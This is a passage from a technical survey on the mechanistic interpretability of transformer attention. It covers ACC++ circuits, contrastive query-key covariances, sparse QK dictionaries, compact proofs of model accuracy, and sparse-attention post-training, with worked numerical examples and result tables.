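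To make this tractable, Franco and Crovella replaced the softmax with "relative attention", a linear measure of how far the attended token's score exceeds the average of all the others. This average can misrepresent a signal's effect on the attention weight. Suppose the attended token has a score of 4, a second token has a score of 2, and eight others have scores of −6. One signal has lowered the second token's score by 1, and another has lowered each of the eight low scores by 1. Removing the first signal would reduce the weight on the attended token from 0.88 to 0.73, while removing the second would hardly change it. Yet the second signal contributes eight times as much to relative attention.

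The successor, ACC++, uses the true attention weight. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, describe the procedure for one head and one pair of tokens:

1. Write the residual stream as a sum of the outputs of all earlier heads and MLPs, plus the token embedding.
2. Project each of these outputs onto each singular direction of the head. Every combination of a component and a direction is a candidate signal.
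3. Calculate how much each candidate $c$ adds to the score of every position $m$. Call this $c_m$. Summed over the candidates, these numbers give the exact scores.
4. Rank the candidates by their effect on the attention weight, then remove them from the top until the weight falls below a threshold.

The ranking uses integrated gradients, a method that averages a gradient along a path. If $p(t)$ is the attention pattern after multiplying all scores by $t$, candidate $c$ receives the credit

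$$\mathrm{IG}_c = \int_0^1 p_j(t)\Big(c_j - \sum_{m \le i} c_m\, p_m(t)\Big)\, dt$$

for attention from position $i$ to position $j$. The path starts from uniform attention at $t = 0$ and ends at the real pattern at $t = 1$. The less extreme patterns along the way avoid the near-zero gradients of a head that attends sharply to one token. A candidate that raises all scores equally gets no credit, while one that lowers a serious rival's score does. The credits add up to the difference between the real weight and uniform attention.

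The threshold is between 1.5 and 2.5 times uniform attention. At 2.5, with 20 tokens to choose from, the search stops once the weight falls below 0.125. It does not recompute the ranking after each removal, so it may not find the smallest possible set.

ACC++ also handles rotary position embeddings with a single SVD per head, by applying each rotation to the token vectors instead of the matrix. This gives the correct scores, but the direction in the original stream that corresponds to a given $u_k$ changes with the token's position.

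The new graphs are much smaller than those from ACC:

| Task | Model | Nodes, ACC | Nodes, ACC++ | Edges, ACC | Edges, ACC++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | Gemma-2 2B | 688 | 87 | 7,086 | 215 |
| | GPT-2 Small | 205 | 85 | 639 | 154 |
| | Pythia-160M | 123 | 76 | 354 | 147 |
| Choosing a later year | GPT-2 Small | 176 | 45 | 594 | 81 |
| | Pythia-160M | 78 | 43 | 177 | 88 |
| Gendered pronouns | Gemma-2 2B | 121 | 8 | 806 | 7 |
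| | GPT-2 Small | 114 | 27 | 263 | 28 |
| | Pythia-160M | 63 | 33 | 132 | 52 |

The smaller ACC++ graphs match the published circuits about as well as the larger ACC graphs did, so much of what ACC included was probably unnecessary. Most ACC++ signals use a single singular direction. Removing these signals changed performance on indirect object identification (IOI) much more than removing random signals did.

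### Different circuits for one task

ACC++ needs only one run of the model per prompt, which makes it practical to compare circuits across prompts. Franco and colleagues did this for IOI, using prompts that varied in wording and in the order of the names. They treated each circuit as a set of edges labelled with singular directions, and grouped circuits by how much these sets overlapped.

For GPT-2 Small, the prompts fell into two distinct groups. The right answer was the first name in one group ("While Justin and Daniel were working at the house, Daniel gave a snack to") and the second name in the other ("Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to"). For Pythia-160M, the groups differed more in wording than in the order of the names.

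The two GPT-2 circuits share many signals, but one of the heads that copy the answer receives different signals in each. When the right name comes second, four earlier heads write a signal at "Kelly" that an automatic labelling system described as "second item in a parallel pair". Another head writes the corresponding signal at "to". This match makes the copying head attend to "Kelly". When the right name comes first, this cue would lead to the wrong answer, and the circuit relies instead on vaguer signs of parallel structure.

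This is a problem for explanations that average over many prompts. The average circuit for IOI would combine mechanisms that the model uses on different prompts, and might not describe any one of those mechanisms. A complete account would also have to explain what determines which mechanism the model uses.

Translating the task gave a similar result. In mGPT, a multilingual model, circuits for English, Spanish, French and Portuguese prompts grouped first by the order of the names and then by language. Languages with more similar syntax had more similar circuits (correlation of 0.83), but this is based on only six language pairs.

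### Contrastive covariances

The SVD finds directions first, and researchers then have to work out what they mean. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, start with a meaning and look for its directions. They choose a property, such as the category of a word, and collect pairs of queries and keys that match in this property and pairs that don't. They keep everything else as similar as they can, then compute

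$$\Delta C = \mathbb{E}\big[q k^{\top} \mid \text{match}\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[q k^{\top} \mid \text{mismatch}\big].$$

An SVD of $\Delta C$ gives two subspaces for the property, one in the queries and one in the keys. The dimension of each is the number of singular values needed to account for 99% of the squared Frobenius norm of $\Delta C$.

Suppose queries and keys each have two entries. The first is 1 for fruit and −1 for animals, and the second is 1 or −1 at random. The product of the first entries is 1 for matching pairs and −1 for mismatched ones, while all other products average zero. So $\Delta C$ has a 2 in the top left corner and zeros elsewhere, and the property is one-dimensional.

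The trace of $\Delta C$ (the sum of its diagonal entries), divided by $\sqrt{d_{\mathrm{head}}}$, is the average difference in score between matching and mismatched pairs. Entries off the diagonal add nothing to this difference. They measure how one entry of the query varies with a different entry of the key, which need not affect attention. A causal test is therefore necessary to show that the head uses a subspace found this way.

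Lee and colleagues first tested the method on a task where they knew the correct answer. They trained single attention heads to find the one item out of 16 that matched a query in two hidden variables, and to return that item's label. When the head had enough dimensions for both variables, the method recovered the dimension of each. Exchanging two items' coordinates in both variables' subspaces moved all the attention from one item to the other. When the variables needed more dimensions than the head had, the head represented them in overlapping directions, and the method no longer recovered the dimension of each correctly.

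Even with enough room, the toy heads split each variable into its independent coordinates, so the units they used were not the variables the researchers had in mind.

They then studied heads in Llama-3.1-8B Instruct that pick out items of a requested category from a list. Each head has 128 dimensions. For each of five categories, such as fruits and vehicles, $\Delta C$ had a single dimension. Exchanging the keys' coordinates in the resulting five-dimensional subspace moved attention from an item in the requested category to one in another category. This worked far better than the same exchange in a random five-dimensional subspace, but it did not move all of the attention, so these heads must also use something else.

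The second case was binding, or keeping track of what belongs with what. The prompts put nine objects in nine boxes and asked which box held a given object, such as the jam. A model can find the answer by the order of the pairs ("the second box") or the identity of the object ("the box with the jam"). Order took up two or three dimensions in most heads, and identity nine or ten. Swapping either the order or the identity part of the keys moved some of the attention to another box, and swapping both moved most of it. Swapping random subspaces had almost no effect. The tests for order used objects that had not appeared in the data for $\Delta C$, which suggests that the subspace represents order rather than particular words.

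Lee and colleagues use these subspaces to divide each attention score into a part for order, a part for identity and an unexplained remainder. In their example, the order part somewhat raised the score of a wrong box, an effect that the softmax would hide. If the subspaces overlap, the division depends on which one they remove from the query first.

### Dictionaries trained on attention patterns

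Contrastive covariances can only find properties that somebody thought to look for. Wynroe and Sharkey tried to learn the relevant features automatically in *Decomposing the QK Circuit with Bilinear Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024). Much of the variation in attention scores has no effect, because the softmax turns all low scores into weights close to zero. They therefore trained one sparse dictionary for queries and another for keys, mainly to reproduce the attention pattern rather than the queries and keys themselves.

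They did this for three layers of GPT-2 Small, with 2,400 features in each dictionary. Only 14 to 20 features per dictionary were active at a time, and the reconstructed attention patterns were close to the real ones. In a rough early comparison, dictionaries trained to reconstruct queries and keys needed about 16,000 features to produce patterns of similar quality.

Wynroe and Sharkey then used a mask to find which feature pairs mattered. Two dictionaries of 2,400 features each, across 12 heads, give about 69 million combinations. The mask was trained to set as many of these as possible to zero while preserving the attention pattern. It removed more than 99.9% of them and left between 25,000 and 51,000 per layer.

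That reduction is smaller than it sounds, because 80–95% of the features in each dictionary were dead. With 120 to 480 live features on each side, only about 170,000 to 2.8 million combinations could matter, and the mask kept between 1% and 30% of them. A layer with tens of thousands of interactions also takes a long time to describe.

Some of the feature pairs made sense. A key-side feature for names paired with one query-side feature for words like prepositions and another for titles that come before a name. A further query-side feature, active on a large share of tokens, paired with a key-side feature for the start of the text. Wynroe and Sharkey suggest that this query-side feature acts as a flag that switches heads off by making them attend to the first token. Many other features and pairs were opaque.

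Putting the reconstructed patterns into the model restored almost all of the predictive quality it lost without the real ones. This is a fairly weak test, since removing the real patterns did much less damage than removing other components.

Jermyn and colleagues tried to avoid the large table of pairs with QK diagonalisation. Their query-side and key-side features come in fixed pairs, so that query feature $f$ interacts only with key feature $f$:

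$$\hat s_{ij} = \sum_f z^Q_{f,i}\; z^K_{f,j} .$$

Here $z^Q_{f,i}$ and $z^K_{f,j}$ are the activities of the two halves of pair $f$ at the query and key positions. Training compares the softmax of these scores with the real attention pattern.

An SVD is already an exact decomposition of this form, with $d_{\mathrm{head}}$ terms for every score. A learned version is useful only if it needs far fewer active terms. Jermyn and colleagues couldn't find a set-up that reduced the normalised error to about 0.25 with well below $d_{\mathrm{head}}$ active features.

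In nearly every variation, about a thousand induction features accounted for almost all of the attention. Many were specific, such as induction on surnames or on syllables that start with C or K. In experiments that covered several heads at once, the remaining features tended to cancel out, with half raising scores and half lowering them. The researchers suspected that a unit of attention needs more than one direction on each side, and began to test features with several directions. Kamath and colleagues, who include several of the same researchers, later used ready-made SAE features instead.

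### How sparse the scores are

Franco and Crovella needed only a few singular directions to account for an attention score, while Jermyn and colleagues could not reproduce attention patterns with a few pairs of directions. These results are compatible because the tasks differ. Reproducing an attention pattern means matching the weight of every query on every key, even for queries whose attention is spread out. Franco and Crovella chose cases where a head attends sharply to one token, then dropped the terms that cancelled.

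Dropping negative terms is reasonable if they are noise, but they can also be part of the mechanism. The head that picks out foreign cities does so by giving the country's own cities low scores, so analysing only the foreign city's score would miss why the head picks it. ACC++ can detect this because it counts what each signal adds to the scores of all positions.

ACC++ can still leave out signals that contributed to an attention weight. Suppose five signals each add 2 to one token's score, other signals subtract 4 in total, and nineteen other tokens have scores of 0. The token's attention weight is then 0.955. Removing three of the five signals lowers its score to 0 and its weight to 0.05, so the search stops. The circuit omits the remaining two signals, which contributed just as much, and the signals that lowered the score. It therefore lists changes that would have stopped the head from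 attending to the token, but doesn't fully explain the weight.

The results for singular directions also rely heavily on IOI. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) reports that GPT-2 Small ranks the right name above the wrong one in 99.3% of 100,000 examples. The prompts are short and follow fixed templates, and only two names are available to the head that copies the answer. The tasks on gendered pronouns and later years add some variety, but they also use short templates. Even the test on The Pile used only 21 tokens of each text. A text of several thousand tokens has many more competing positions, so a list of signals might have to be much longer.

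### Directions without labels

Researchers can use an unlabelled direction to identify which earlier components caused a head to attend, and to predict what will happen when they remove what those components wrote. But until they know what the direction represents, they can't tell which other texts would produce the same behaviour, so they can explain only one case at a time.

Franco and colleagues tested how often they could label the signals in IOI circuits. For each of tens of thousands of signals, a language model wrote a description based on the texts where the signal was strongest, and a model judged whether the description fitted those texts better than random texts. By this standard, 63% of signals were interpretable in GPT-2 Small, 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma-2 2B. The standard is lenient, since a description passes if it does reliably better than chance. The share is also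 lowest in the largest of the three models, which is discouraging for explaining still larger ones.

The subspaces of Lee and colleagues have labels from the start, but they leave an unexplained remainder that may contain properties nobody has thought of. Finding subspaces automatically would not fully solve this. As Lee and colleagues point out, several components of a score may all favour the same token, and it is then unclear how to tell what each one means.

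A label also does not explain how the model computed the property. ACC++ traces signals from head to head, but when an MLP wrote a signal, ACC++ does not trace what caused the MLP to write it. A circuit can show that a head attended to "Kelly" because of a signal for the second item in a pair without showing how the model identified "Kelly" as the second item.

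## How the number of interactions sets the length of an explanation

The length of a complete explanation depends largely on how many interactions it has to include. Feature pairs and singular directions can make a single attention score fairly easy to describe, but a model computes an enormous number of scores, and a complete explanation has to cover all of them.

### Counting the terms

Suppose 100 features are active at the query position and 100 at the key position. With a bias and an error term, each side has 102 parts, so one attention score has $102^2 = 10{,}404$ terms. Suppose also that the model has 144 attention heads, like GPT-2 Small, and that the query can attend to 1,000 key positions. These numbers are hypothetical but realistic.

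| Assumption | Terms for one query |
|---|---|
| Every term counts | about 1.5 billion |
| Each head attends to only 10 positions | about 15 million |
| In addition, 10 feature pairs are enough for each score | 14,400 |

Even the last row covers only one query. A text of 1,000 tokens has 1,000 queries, so the full list for that text would have about 14 million terms. A list that covers every text must also include the feature pairs that never occur in this one. With 10,000 features in the dictionary, there are 100 million possible pairs per head, or 14.4 billion for the model.

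### Positions, heads and feature pairs

The table assumes that heads attend to few positions and that few feature pairs make up a score. Explanations of attribution graphs can also be shorter if only a few heads carry each edge. If 5 of the 144 heads carry an edge between two positions, and 10 feature pairs are enough to explain each head's score, 50 terms explain the attention behind that edge.

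None of these kinds of sparsity guarantees the others. A head that detects duplicate tokens may attend to a single position, but Franco and Crovella found that its score involves many directions. A head that attends to nouns may need only one feature pair, but in a long text it attends to hundreds of positions. And fifty heads could together carry one graph edge, even if each attends to a single position because of a single feature pair.

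Sparse attention also shortens an explanation less than the table suggests. If a head attends to only 10 of 1,000 positions, we still have to show that the other 990 have low scores. A simple way to do this is to find one upper limit for all the low scores. Suppose one position has a score of 10 and 999 others have scores just below 0. If we can show that none of the others exceeds 0, we can guarantee that the first position gets at least about 96% of the attention. If we can only show that none exceeds 5, the guarantee drops to about 13%, although the head behaves the same in both cases.

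### Why small terms matter

Keeping 10 of 10,404 terms leaves out 10,394. Suppose each of these is 0.001 in size. If they all have the same sign, their total is about 10.4 in size. If their signs are random, they mostly cancel, and the total is typically about 0.1 in size.

After the softmax, this difference can have a large effect on the attention weights. If the ten large terms give one position a score 2 higher than its only competitor's, that position should get 88% of the attention. An omitted total of 0.1 hardly changes this, but an omitted total of 3 in the competitor's favour lowers the share to 27%, and one of 10.4 lowers it to 0.02%. The error then enters the residual stream, where it can affect the attention scores of later layers.

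We can easily check whether the small terms cancel on one text, because the model computes the exact score anyway. But to leave them out of an explanation that covers every text, we need an argument that they always cancel.

### Explanations as proofs

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) devised a test that doesn't let researchers drop terms without justification. They use an explanation of a model to prove that the model's accuracy over all possible inputs is at least some value, called the bound. Where the explanation leaves something out, they must assume the worst case. A good explanation should make the proof short and keep the bound close to the true accuracy.

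There are two trivial extremes. Running the model on every input gives the exact accuracy, but it is the longest proof. Proving that the accuracy is at least 0% takes no work at all. Between the two, Gross and colleagues measure a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations it takes to calculate the bound. (A proof also needs a general theorem that the calculation is valid for any such model, but this part is short by comparison.)

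Their models read four numbers between 0 and 63 and have to output the largest. Each model is a transformer with one layer, one attention head, and no MLPs or normalisation. The researchers trained 151 of them from different random starting points and devised 102 proof strategies. The models' average accuracy was 99.92%.

All the models work in much the same way. The QK circuit makes the head attend more to larger numbers. Raising a number by 1 raises its attention score by about 1.236, which multiplies its weight relative to the others by about 3.44. If the input contains one 40 and three 39s, the 40 gets about 53% of the attention. The OV circuit then copies whatever the head attends to. The order of the numbers and the direct path from the last number to the output hardly matter.

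Many interactions don't require a long explanation if a simple rule generates them, as in this QK circuit. Its table of scores has $64 \times 64 = 4{,}096$ entries, one for each pair of query number and key number. But the table's largest singular value is about 620 times the next one, and the scores depend almost entirely on the key, so a list of 64 numbers describes the table well. The rule that the score rises by about 1.236 with each step up in the key number is shorter still.

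### One proof compared with brute force

The brute-force proof runs the model on all $64^4$ inputs, about 16.8 million, and takes roughly $2^{47}$ operations. The "cubic" proof, named after the way its cost grows with the number of possible tokens, needs far fewer cases:

1. Compute five tables once. They give the attention scores by number and by position, the output of the head by number and by position, and the effect of the direct path. Together they have 12,800 entries.
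2. Group the inputs by their largest number and their last number. The last number matters because the model answers at that position, so it supplies the query.
3. Replace the remaining numbers with copies of one number. For the input (12, 30, 50, 7), this gives (12, 12, 50, 7) and (30, 30, 50, 7).
4. For each of these cases, assume the least favourable order and the least favourable effect of position. Check that the logit for 50 is still the highest.
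5. Count the inputs that the successful cases cover, and treat all the others as errors.

The third step saves the most work, and it is valid because the head's output is a weighted average. Gross and colleagues prove that changing the 12 to 30 and changing the 30 to 12 have opposite effects on how far the head raises a wrong answer above the right one, so one of the two simplified inputs is always at least as bad as the original. The proof works only because it includes the actual attention scores. A simpler argument would allow all the attention to go to the worst number in the input, so the head would ignore the 50 and the bound would be 0%.

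Fewer than 200,000 cases remain, and the tables make each one quick to check. The calculation takes about $2^{25}$ operations, roughly four million times fewer than brute force, and guarantees an average accuracy of 95.3%. The models also answer most of the other inputs correctly, but the proof can't guarantee this because it has to allow for combinations of effects that are worse than the real ones.

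The cubic proof saves more computation over brute force as the input gets longer. With 20 numbers, brute force would take about $2^{148}$ operations, or $2^{70}$ times the compute used to train GPT-3. The cubic proof took less than two minutes and guaranteed an accuracy of at least 88.4%.

### Shorter proofs and weaker bounds

The remaining 100 strategies are "sub-cubic" proofs, which use more of the explanation. Since small numbers get little attention, these proofs assign the same worst-case contribution to every number far enough below the largest. If an input's second-largest number is too close to the largest, they count the input as an error. They also compute the worst case for each of several parts of the model separately, to avoid going through every combination.

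| Proof | Operations | Unexplained dimensions | Average bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | $2^{47}$ | $2^{30}$ | 99.9% |
| Cubic | $2^{25}$ | $2^{14}$ | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | $2^{21}$ | $2^{13}$ | 70.2% |
| Sub-cubic, without the averaging trick | $2^{21}$ | $2^{13}$ | 34.9% |
| Sub-cubic, with a low-rank QK table | $2^{22}$ | $2^{12}$ | 67.5% |

The unexplained dimensions are the numbers one must still look up after accepting the proof's assumptions about the model's structure. The brute-force proof has no such assumptions, so one must look up a separate logit for each of the 64 possible answers to each of the 16.8 million inputs, or about $2^{30}$ numbers. The cubic proof requires only the entries in its five tables.

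The averaging trick avoids the looseness that arises when a proof bounds two parts of a model separately. Suppose one part contributes $y$ and another contributes $-y$, where $y$ lies between 0 and 10. The sum is always 0, but adding the separate minima, 0 and −10, gives −10, which would require $y$ to be 0 and 10 at once. The trick moves the predictable part of one contribution into the other before taking the minima. It doubled the average bound with about the same amount of computation.

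Overall, shorter proofs gave weaker bounds. Among proofs of the same type, the bounds were tighter for models that fitted the explanation more closely. For example, proofs that treat the QK table as rank one gave tighter bounds for models whose tables were closer to rank one. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), which proposes criteria for judging explanations of neural networks, values compact proofs because they measure accuracy and simplicity together.

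Gross and colleagues couldn't shorten the part of the proof about the OV circuit. They had to compute the circuit's full table, partly because they don't understand how it copies 64 different numbers through only 32 dimensions. Even a tight bound on accuracy would not be a complete explanation, since accuracy depends only on which logit is largest, not on the exact logits.

### Errors without structure

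The QK table is the product of four matrices: the embedding, the query matrix, the key matrix and the embedding again. A rank-one approximation of the whole table has a small error. Approximating each of the four matrices separately would take less computation, and what each approximation leaves out has little structure. But the researchers cannot rule out that these remainders reinforce each other, so a proof has to assume that they do. The resulting limit on the error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the bound worthless.

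Gross and colleagues call this the problem of compounding structureless errors. It resembles the problem of the 10,394 small terms, which usually cancel for no reason that anyone can state briefly, and it gets worse with depth. Suppose each layer could make an error five times larger but in practice leaves its size unchanged. After ten layers, the worst-case error is nearly ten million times the real one. The researchers speculate that there is often no short, understandable reason why errors don't build up from layer to layer.

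They suggest that future work might settle for heuristic guarantees about typical cases. Such a guarantee could be based on the assumption that the small terms are unrelated and add up to about 0.1, without allowing for a total of 10.4. The explanation could then be much shorter, but it would be wrong whenever the small terms had a common cause.

### Larger models and models with normalisation

The direct follow-ups also used small networks. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) studied networks with one hidden layer and no attention that learn to combine permutations of five objects. Earlier researchers had given two explanations of these networks, but neither led to a useful bound. A fuller explanation gave a proof that ran three times faster than brute force and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks.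 Compact proofs can therefore expose gaps in a plausible explanation.

*Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) criticises an earlier account of MLPs that add numbers as on a clock face, because that account listed the result for every possible input. Such a list is accurate, but it doesn't compress anything and becomes impractical for larger inputs.

Writing a new proof by hand for every model is another bottleneck. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) outlines how to derive one from a crosscoder, a sparse dictionary with a single set of features for the activations of many layers. If $\varepsilon_{l-1}$ is the limit on the dictionary's error after layer $l-1$, the limit after the next layer is

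$$\varepsilon_l = K_l\,\varepsilon_{l-1} + \tau_l .$$

Here $K_l$ is the largest factor by which layer $l$ can stretch the difference between two inputs. To find $\tau_l$, one applies the layer to the dictionary's reconstruction of its input and measures how far the result is from the dictionary's reconstruction of its output. Part of $\tau_l$ comes from features that interact inside the layer, so more interaction weakens the proof.

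In TinyStories-Instruct-33M, a small story-writing model, the strongest feature made up only 30% of the total feature input to an MLP neuron on average. Penalising the other features during the crosscoder's training raised this to 60% with almost no increase in reconstruction error. The errors are still too large to prove anything useful about the complete model, but the bounds for single MLP layers are informative. The method does not yet handle attention. Its explicit formula for interactions covers only MLPs, and the simplified derivation leaves out how tokens influence each other.

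Other researchers have tried to prove less about more realistic models. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* takes one sentence at a time and calculates how wrong an SAE or a transcoder for GPT-2 could be on any variant made by replacing words with synonyms. At layer 1, the SAE's error in any entry of the residual stream is typically below 1. The guarantees get worse in later layers, but so do the errors on variants chosen to produce large errors, so the proof method is not the only cause. Retraining one SAE for this purpose reduced the guaranteed limit on its error by about 90%, but only two or three of its 20 strongest features were certain to stay among the strongest. The method treats each layer separately because current verification software cannot follow a whole set of inputs through the full model.

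*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) deals with attention more directly, by calculating how a limited set of changes to an input spreads through transformer blocks, including softmax and layer normalisation. The method preserves the exact facts that attention weights sum to one and that layer normalisation produces vectors with a mean of zero. It can certify, for instance, that the same positions receive the most attention throughout the set. This is stronger than freezing the attention pattern on a single prompt, but it covers only the neighbourhood of one input, whereas Gross and colleagues covered every input to their toy models.

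### Whether a faithful explanation has to be long

Gross and colleagues suggest two possible reasons for their weak bounds. One is that researchers don't yet understand the models well enough, in which case better explanations will give better bounds. The other is that no one can compress a trained model without losing something. If so, a faithful explanation has to be long, because even the best short one leaves out part of what the model does.

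Some of an explanation's length may be harmless. A model that can name the capitals of 200 countries has to store about 200 separate facts, because no rule generates them. A list of those facts would be long but easy to understand. Errors with no structure are a bigger problem, because describing them adds length without informing the reader.

*Towards Verifiable Transformers* gives some support to the view that faithful explanations have to be long. It describes a search of a GPT-2-sized model for circuits that perform two very similar tasks: choosing a closing quotation mark that matches the opening one, and choosing a closing bracket. Small circuits were repeatedly close to perfect. One for brackets gave the right answer on 255 of 256 new prompts, and one for quotation marks, with only 17 edges, on 511 of 512. The only bracket circuit that made no errors on new prompts kept 340 edges and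 all 144 attention heads.

For quotation marks, the paper did find a three-edge circuit, which a solver verified on 1,280 prompts. To get this circuit, its author replaced the relevant head's attention pattern with a simple program and retrained the head's value and output weights, so the proof applies to the altered model. In the original model, removing the two heads that the search had first selected still left 1,256 of the 1,280 answers correct. An explanation of that model would have to include whatever backup mechanism produced those answers.

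This evidence is limited because a better search might find a smaller bracket circuit that makes no errors. But both tasks require the model to detect an opening mark and copy its type, so task difficulty can't easily explain why one circuit needs so many more heads. The paper attributes the difference to how the trained model distributes the two behaviours over its components. A different training method might distribute them more sparsely.

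## Models trained to use few attention connections

Ordinary training rewards a model for good predictions, however complicated its method. *Sparse Attention Post-Training for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Draye, Lei et al., 2026) illustrates this with a small transformer that adds two-digit numbers. The model added correctly whether or not it was trained with a penalty on attention edges. Without the penalty, it spread information about each digit over all the token positions. With the penalty, it learned a method that can be read off its attention patterns. In the first layer, each digit of the answer attends to the digits that are added to produce it. In the second, it attends to the carry, but only if there is one.

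The same penalty can simplify language models that have already been trained.

### A gate on every attention edge

Penalising the attention weights themselves would not be enough. The softmax never gives a weight of exactly zero, so a head could still move information through many tiny weights. Keeping only the $k$ largest weights does give true zeros, but every head then has to use the same number of edges in every context. Draye and colleagues put a gate on each attention edge instead:

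$$g_{ij} \sim \mathrm{Bernoulli}\big(\sigma(q_i \cdot k_j)\big), \qquad \mathrm{head}_i = W_O \sum_{j \le i} g_{ij}\, A_{ij}\, v_j .$$

The gate $g_{ij}$ is either 1 (open) or 0 (closed), and a closed gate lets no content through. The better the query matches the key, the more likely the gate is to be open. Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, not a normalisation scale. A random choice between 0 and 1 has no useful gradient, so training uses a smooth approximation.

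Training then minimises the expected number of open gates while keeping the prediction loss $\mathcal{L}$ at or below a target $\tau$. It does this by solving

$$\max_{\lambda > 0}\; \min_{\theta}\; \Big[\sum_{i,j} \sigma(q_i \cdot k_j) + \lambda\,(\mathcal{L} - \tau)\Big],$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's weights and the sum covers all heads and layers. When the loss is below the target, $\lambda$ falls, and the pressure to close gates grows. When the loss is above the target, $\lambda$ rises, and good predictions matter more again. This happened when the loss of one model jumped partway through training. The pressure eased by itself until the model had recovered.

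Both the gates and the constraint come from SPARTAN, a world model published by Lei, Schölkopf and Posner in 2025 that predicts how scenes made up of separate objects change. For language models, Draye and colleagues found it helpful to add a term that keeps the new model's predictions close to the original's.

### Loss and remaining edges

They retrained GPT-2 Small and OLMo-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. This took one and two weeks respectively on a single GPU.

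| | GPT-2 Small | OLMo-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Length of training texts | 64 tokens | 512 tokens |
| Loss of the original model | 3.48 | 2.24 |
| Target loss | 3.50 | 2.29 |
| Loss after sparse training | 3.501 | 2.287 |
| Attention edges still open | 0.22% | 0.44% |

OLMo also did about as well as before on a range of standard benchmarks.

A GPT-2 head has 2,080 possible edges on a 64-token text, because each token can attend only to itself and earlier ones. If the percentage refers to these edges, the average head keeps four or five per text, so most heads have no edges for most tokens. All 144 heads together keep about 660 edges, or ten per token. The average OLMo head keeps about 580 edges on a 512-token text, or roughly one per token.

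When a head has no useful information to retrieve, it can now close all its gates instead of using the first token as an attention sink. In the sparse GPT-2, attention to the first token is close to zero from the sixth layer on, while in the original it stays high through the later layers.

Sparsity probably raised GPT-2's loss by more than the 0.02 shown in the table. The sparse model was trained on roughly 20 billion extra tokens of OpenWebText, going by the listed settings, and the table compares it with a model that had no extra training. When Baroni and colleagues gave an ordinary GPT-2 Small extra training on OpenWebText, its loss fell by 0.09. If a dense control would have improved by a similar amount here, sparsity raised the loss by about 0.1.

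A smaller experiment on longer texts does have a proper control. Draye and colleagues trained a dense and a sparse version of a Llama model with 1 billion parameters on the same 5 billion tokens, with up to 8,192 tokens of context. The sparse version kept about 0.4% of its edges and had a similar loss. On two tests of finding a fact hidden in a long text, the dense version scored 0.918 and 0.925, and the sparse version scored 0.919 and 0.922. Draye and colleagues call this preliminary and say that tasks which require dense attention still need study. The tests also suit sparse attention, since a head needs to attend to only a few positions to find one hidden fact.

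### Smaller circuits

To compare circuits, they gave each model pairs of prompts with different correct answers. They ranked heads by how much each affected the model's preference for the right answer. Then they kept the highest-ranked heads, replaced the outputs of the others with constants, and counted how many heads were needed to preserve 90% of the preference. They did the same for individual attention edges.

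On a prompt that repeats a string of letters, GPT-2 needed 61 heads before sparse training and 9 afterwards. The 9 heads also have cleaner patterns, with each token attending to a single earlier position at a fixed distance. GPT-2 was also tested on IOI and on choosing a later year, and OLMo on a longer version of IOI and on completing the documentation of a Python function. On these four tasks, the sparse models' circuits had 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer edges.

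Even the largest of these reductions is smaller than the reduction in the models as a whole, which kept only one in 450 edges (GPT-2) or one in 230 (OLMo). So the circuits in the dense models probably didn't need most of the edges that training removed. The 90% threshold also matters, because removing the last few errors can take far more heads, as with the bracket circuits in *Towards Verifiable Transformers*.

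A second test examined which heads carry each edge in an attribution graph. Draye and colleagues trained cross-layer transcoders on both versions of GPT-2 and drew ten graphs. They measured how much of an edge runs through a head by computing the edge's weight with and without that head blocked. The sparse model needed 3.4 times fewer heads and 16.1 times fewer query-key pairs to account for 90% of an average edge. The work on each graph took minutes instead of hours, because when attention patterns are frozen, a closed gate contributes exactly zero and needs no calculation.

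OLMo is missing from this test because training transcoders for it would have cost too much. The evidence that sparse attention simplifies feature-level explanations therefore comes from one small model.

### The opposite of "large"

The sparse GPT-2 completes the prompt 'The opposite of "large" is "' with "small". The attribution graph for this prediction has 459 features, 82 of which remain after pruning. Most of them belong to one of four groups, which relate to opposites, size, text in quotation marks, and the answer "small".

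In the graph, the features for size at the token "large" connect directly to the answer. Five attention edges in late layers, each in a different head, carry 80% of this direct influence. They work in parallel, all running from the last token to "large". The dense GPT-2 needs more than forty heads to reach the same share.

To find out why these heads attend to "large", Draye and colleagues next traced the queries and keys back to features in the graph. The query at the last token depends mainly on features for quoted text, while the key at "large" depends on features for size and for opposites. (A diagram in the paper swaps the two lists, which must be a mistake because a feature at the last token cannot affect a key at an earlier one.) On this explanation, earlier layers mark "large" as the word whose opposite is needed, the open quotation mark causes the last token to attend to such a word,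 and the OV circuits turn largeness into smallness.

Draye and colleagues say this agrees with what Kamath and colleagues found for a French antonym prompt in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The OV circuits do agree, but on the French prompt the "opposite" features were on the query side. The French case also has stronger support, because Kamath and colleagues confirmed it with an intervention, whereas the GPT-2 case is based only on attributions.

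About 18% of the influence on the answer in the GPT-2 graph still comes from error nodes.

### What the gates leave unexplained

Whether a gate opens depends only on the match between one query and one key, so positions do not compete at that step. To explain why an edge is closed, it is enough to show that one number is well below zero.

The strength of an open edge also depends on the closed positions, because the gates come after the softmax. A position with a closed gate supplies no content, but its score still counts in the softmax's denominator. For example, in a head with queries and keys of length 64, one position might have a dot product of 5 with the query while fifty others have −5. The first gate is then almost certainly open and nearly all the others are closed. The scores are the dot products divided by 8, so the open position gets a weight of only 0.07. If the fifty dot products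 were −40, the same gates would be closed, but the open position would have a weight of 0.85. An explanation of how much content the head moves therefore has to cover the other fifty positions too. This would be easy if trained models keep their closed positions at very low scores, which they may do, but the penalty doesn't require it.

A model with few attention edges can also still depend on many feature pairs, because the penalty acts only on positions. Draye and colleagues list the features that affect the query and those that affect the key, but they don't measure how many pairs it takes to account for an attention score in either version of GPT-2. They could easily compare the two versions this way with the dictionaries they already have.

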